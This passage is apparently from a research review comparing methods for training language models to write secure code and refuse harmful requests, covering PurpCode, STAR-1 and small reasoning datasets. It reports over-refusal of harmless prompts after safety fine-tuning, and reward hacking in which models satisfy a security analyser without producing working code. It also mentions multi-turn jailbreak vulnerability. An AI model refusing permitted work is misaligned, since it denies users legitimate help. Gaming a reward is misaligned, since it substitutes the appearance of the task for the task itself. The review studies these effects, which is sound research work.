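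Under the formula, the model also learns nothing from a prompt when every answer to it earns the same reward. In one run, about 43,500 prompts produced a mixture of good and bad answers, so the model learned from fewer prompts than the dataset contained.

### What each stage changed

Liu and colleagues applied the recipe to the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Each cell in the table gives the scores before training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better throughout.

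| Test | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code, contest attacks | 47.9 → 59.1 → 79.3% | 45.8 → 63.2 → 77.6% |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6 → 54.7 → 98.4% | 29.2 → 71.4 → 94.8% |
| Correct and secure code, CWEval | 48.0 → 52.0 → 52.0% | 40.0 → 40.0 → 48.0% |
| Safe replies to malicious requests, CyberSecEval | 99.1 → 99.1 → 96.2% | 98.0 → 99.9 → 99.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, CyberSecEval | 90.1 → 93.9 → 97.9% | 84.4 → 62.5 → 92.7% |
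| Harmless requests answered securely, XSCode | 83.9 → 84.7 → 97.3% | 86.6 → 84.6 → 93.5% |
| Utility, HumanEval+ | 79.9 → 81.1 → 82.4% | 83.5 → 81.1 → 83.5% |
| Utility, MBPP+ | 68.5 → 64.0 → 66.4% | 75.1 → 74.9 → 74.1% |

SFT and reinforcement learning both reduced vulnerabilities. Reinforcement learning contributed more for the smaller model, while SFT contributed more for the larger one on the first two tests. CodeLMSec uses CodeQL rather than CodeGuru, the analyser that supplied the reward, so the gains don't come only from learning to satisfy one tool.

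The gains on CWEval, which also requires the code to work, were much smaller. Its scores are all multiples of 4%, which fits a test of 25 tasks, so the 14B model gained one task and the 32B model gained two. These gains are too small to show that either model writes correct and secure code more often.

SFT alone sometimes caused serious over-refusal. The 32B model answered 84.4% of CyberSecEval's harmless requests before SFT and 62.5% afterwards, even though the training traces were meant to teach it to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate above its level before SFT.

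The malicious-request results are little help in judging either stage, since the models were already close to the maximum score. They may have scored this high because their standing instructions during testing included the list of disallowed content. Liu and colleagues attribute the 14B model's drop to 96.2% to randomness. Unsafe replies rose from 9 to 38 out of 1,000 requests, which is too large a rise to come from chance in the choice of test requests. But training runs do vary, and another run with a different method of selecting prompts scored 99.2%.

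If the traces taught general rules, the model should also write more secure code in languages other than Python, the only one the team trained for. After SFT, the 32B model's share of secure code rose by 8.6 points in Python but by at most 4.8 in each of seven other languages, and it fell slightly in C++. Reinforcement learning then added 11.1 points in Python and an average of about 12 in the others, including almost 30 in Java. Most of the transfer between languages therefore came during reinforcement learning, which used a larger set of prompts than the SFT stage.

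The 32B model remained vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, resisting 87.8% of ActorAttack conversations compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because reinforcement learning used only single messages.

### STAR-1: 1,000 selected examples

The strongest published case for small reasoning sets concerns harmful requests in general. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories, such as violence and privacy. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with its policy and had it write reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored every example from 1 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning.

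Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three criteria. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the team repeatedly removed an example from an over-represented source and category. This process required generating 41 times as many examples as the final dataset contains, so a developer saves on training but not on producing the data.

The team fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The average share of safe answers across four tests rose by 40 points, while scores on five reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1 points. Coding results were less even, with HumanEval scores falling by up to 5.5 points for four of the models and rising by 7.4 points for the largest.

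Wang and colleagues also compared dataset sizes by training two models on SafeChain, an earlier collection of about 40,000 examples with reasoning, and on a random sample of 1,000 of those examples.

| Training data | Safety, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% | 44.2% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% | 40.0% | 59.7% |
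| STAR-1 method, lower-scoring 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 43.0% | 57.4% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added 5.2 and 3.5 points of safety. Switching to 1,000 STAR-1 examples added about 25 points, and roughly half of that gain came from choosing higher-scoring examples. This is good evidence that the content of the training data can matter more than the amount. The comparison doesn't show that 1,000 is the right number of examples, because it includes no model trained on all 40,961 STAR-1 candidates or on a few hundred of the best.

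The 1,000 requests were all harmful, and the models trained on them refused too many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless versions of the same requests and added up to 915 of them, with reasoning, to the training data. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that two models answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1% on average, while safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Are ten examples enough?

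Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested far less data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten examples, and on about 1,000, from each of three datasets. One, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other two, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, contain fuller reasoning. Before training, the model gave safe answers 38.3% of the time and answered all the harmless prompts.

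| Dataset | Safe answers, 10 examples | About 1,000 | Harmless prompts answered, 10 examples | About 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse, with or without much reasoning, but it also refused at least 48% of harmless prompts. Training on R1-ACT's full dataset gave much better results on harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the full set's composition, since it includes examples where the model concludes that a request is not harmful, while the ten-example version contained only harmful requests. A sample of ten can also vary a lot from one draw to the next, and the paper reports one result per dataset.

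STAR-1 reduced reasoning accuracy much more here than in its developers' tests. The model's average on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 40.7% with STAR-1 and to 18.5% with DirectRefusal. Xie and colleagues trained a different model at five times the learning rate and capped its answers at 5,000 tokens, so the loss evidently depends on more than the data. Increasing the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 also lowered reasoning accuracy, from 56.6% to 16.4%.

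Small sets are also popular for teaching reasoning in general. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough and that adding more can hurt. None of this work measured how many traces a model needs to learn 90 kinds of software weakness. The figure of 1,000 may not apply to that task, because each weakness has its own remedy, whereas refusing is a single habit.

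### Is it the reasoning that helps?

The most direct check is to remove the reasoning but keep the requests and final answers. Wang and colleagues did this with STAR-1, for both reasoning models and ordinary chat models. The table shows average safety.

| Model | Before | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
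| Reasoning, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Both versions had the same teacher, so the teacher's answers alone can't explain the reasoning models' larger gains. But the ordinary models did slightly better without the traces, so part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from keeping the format they were used to. Adding traces when fine-tuning an ordinary coding assistant may therefore not make it safer.

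Deleting the traces also shortened the examples, so this test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length. Two other results give some evidence that length isn't the main cause. SafeChain also has long reasoning, yet 1,000 of its examples improved safety far less than 1,000 from STAR-1. Kim and Kim's one-sentence reasons reduced over-refusal about as well as longer ones. A stronger control would use traces of the same length that apply the wrong rules.

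Safety data may also work better on models that resemble the teacher that produced it, as Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond SFT*. They found that training on STAR-1 raised safety, scored from 0 to 1, by 0.39 for a model descended from DeepSeek-R1 but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny. Granite started out safer but finished with a lower score than the other model, so it still had room to improve. STAR-1's text was also less predictable for Granite, which supports their explanation.

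Xie and colleagues had the student rewrite the teacher's reasoning and answers in its own words before training. With R1-ACT, safety stayed at 98.4% while the reasoning average rose from 21.1% to 42.3%. With STAR-1, the reasoning average rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%. The teacher's wording seems to account for some of the lost usefulness but little of the safety. The content still came from the teacher. PurpCode depends less on a teacher because its student normally wrote its own traces, though a stronger model wrote many of the prompts and experts provided the rules.

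SFT on reasoning examples also improved PurpCode's scores before reinforcement learning began. But Liu and colleagues didn't train a version on the same answers without the reasoning, so even that gain could come from the checked, secure programs. They report, without giving figures, that reinforcement learning without SFT was ineffective in a preliminary experiment because the original model couldn't produce good safety reasoning to build on.

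### Preference training and reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Jia and colleagues compared the methods on two reasoning models. They used a dataset called R2D-R1 for SFT, and pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning from the same dataset for CPO, a form of preference training. For reinforcement learning, they used STAR-1's requests without its answers, and a separate model scored the student's responses. In the table, safety is the score on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse risky requests, and mathematics is accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition.

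| Training | Safety, DeepSeek 7B | Mathematics | Safety, Qwen3 8B | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 46.3% | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 39.6% | 0.43 | 60.1% |
| CPO, R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 41.7% | 0.55 | 68.3% |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 requests | 0.66 | 49.5% | 0.58 | 75.2% |

On the same dataset, preference training made Qwen3 safer than SFT did and preserved more of its mathematical ability. It did not make the DeepSeek model any safer on this test, and changing the dataset made a much larger difference than changing the method. Reinforcement learning beat SFT by 0.07 for both models. However, the experiment did not test for over-refusal, so some of that gain could come from the models refusing more requests in general.

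The students here could already reason at length, which may be why reinforcement learning worked without the preparatory stage that PurpCode needed.

Liu and colleagues compared their 14B model, PurpCode, with one trained by ProSec's preference method, which uses no safety reasoning. ProSec's model wrote secure code on 75.5% of CyberSecEval's coding tasks, compared with 68.2% for PurpCode after SFT and 76.6% after reinforcement learning. It also answered 96.3% of XSCode's prompts securely, compared with 84.7% for PurpCode after SFT. HokieTokie's DPO stage had likewise reduced vulnerabilities about as much as the 54,000 SFT examples used before it. But ProSec's model gave safe replies to only 82.5% of malicious requests, down from 99.1% before training. ProSec's data was designed to make code secure, so this loss is further evidence that such data doesn't preserve refusals.

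A model trained on scores of its own answers can learn to earn the reward without writing useful code, a risk that imitation doesn't carry. In *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026), a small pilot study, an analyser found no weaknesses in any program after reinforcement learning, but at most 5% of programs passed even one test. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a static analyser as the only source of its security reward. The reward kept rising during training, but the share of new tasks solved both correctly and securely eventually fell. PurpCode's reward for secure coding also came from an analyser and didn't depend on whether the program worked. The reward for its separate coding prompts did, and those prompts made up a third of the reinforcement learning set, which may be why the model's utility held up.
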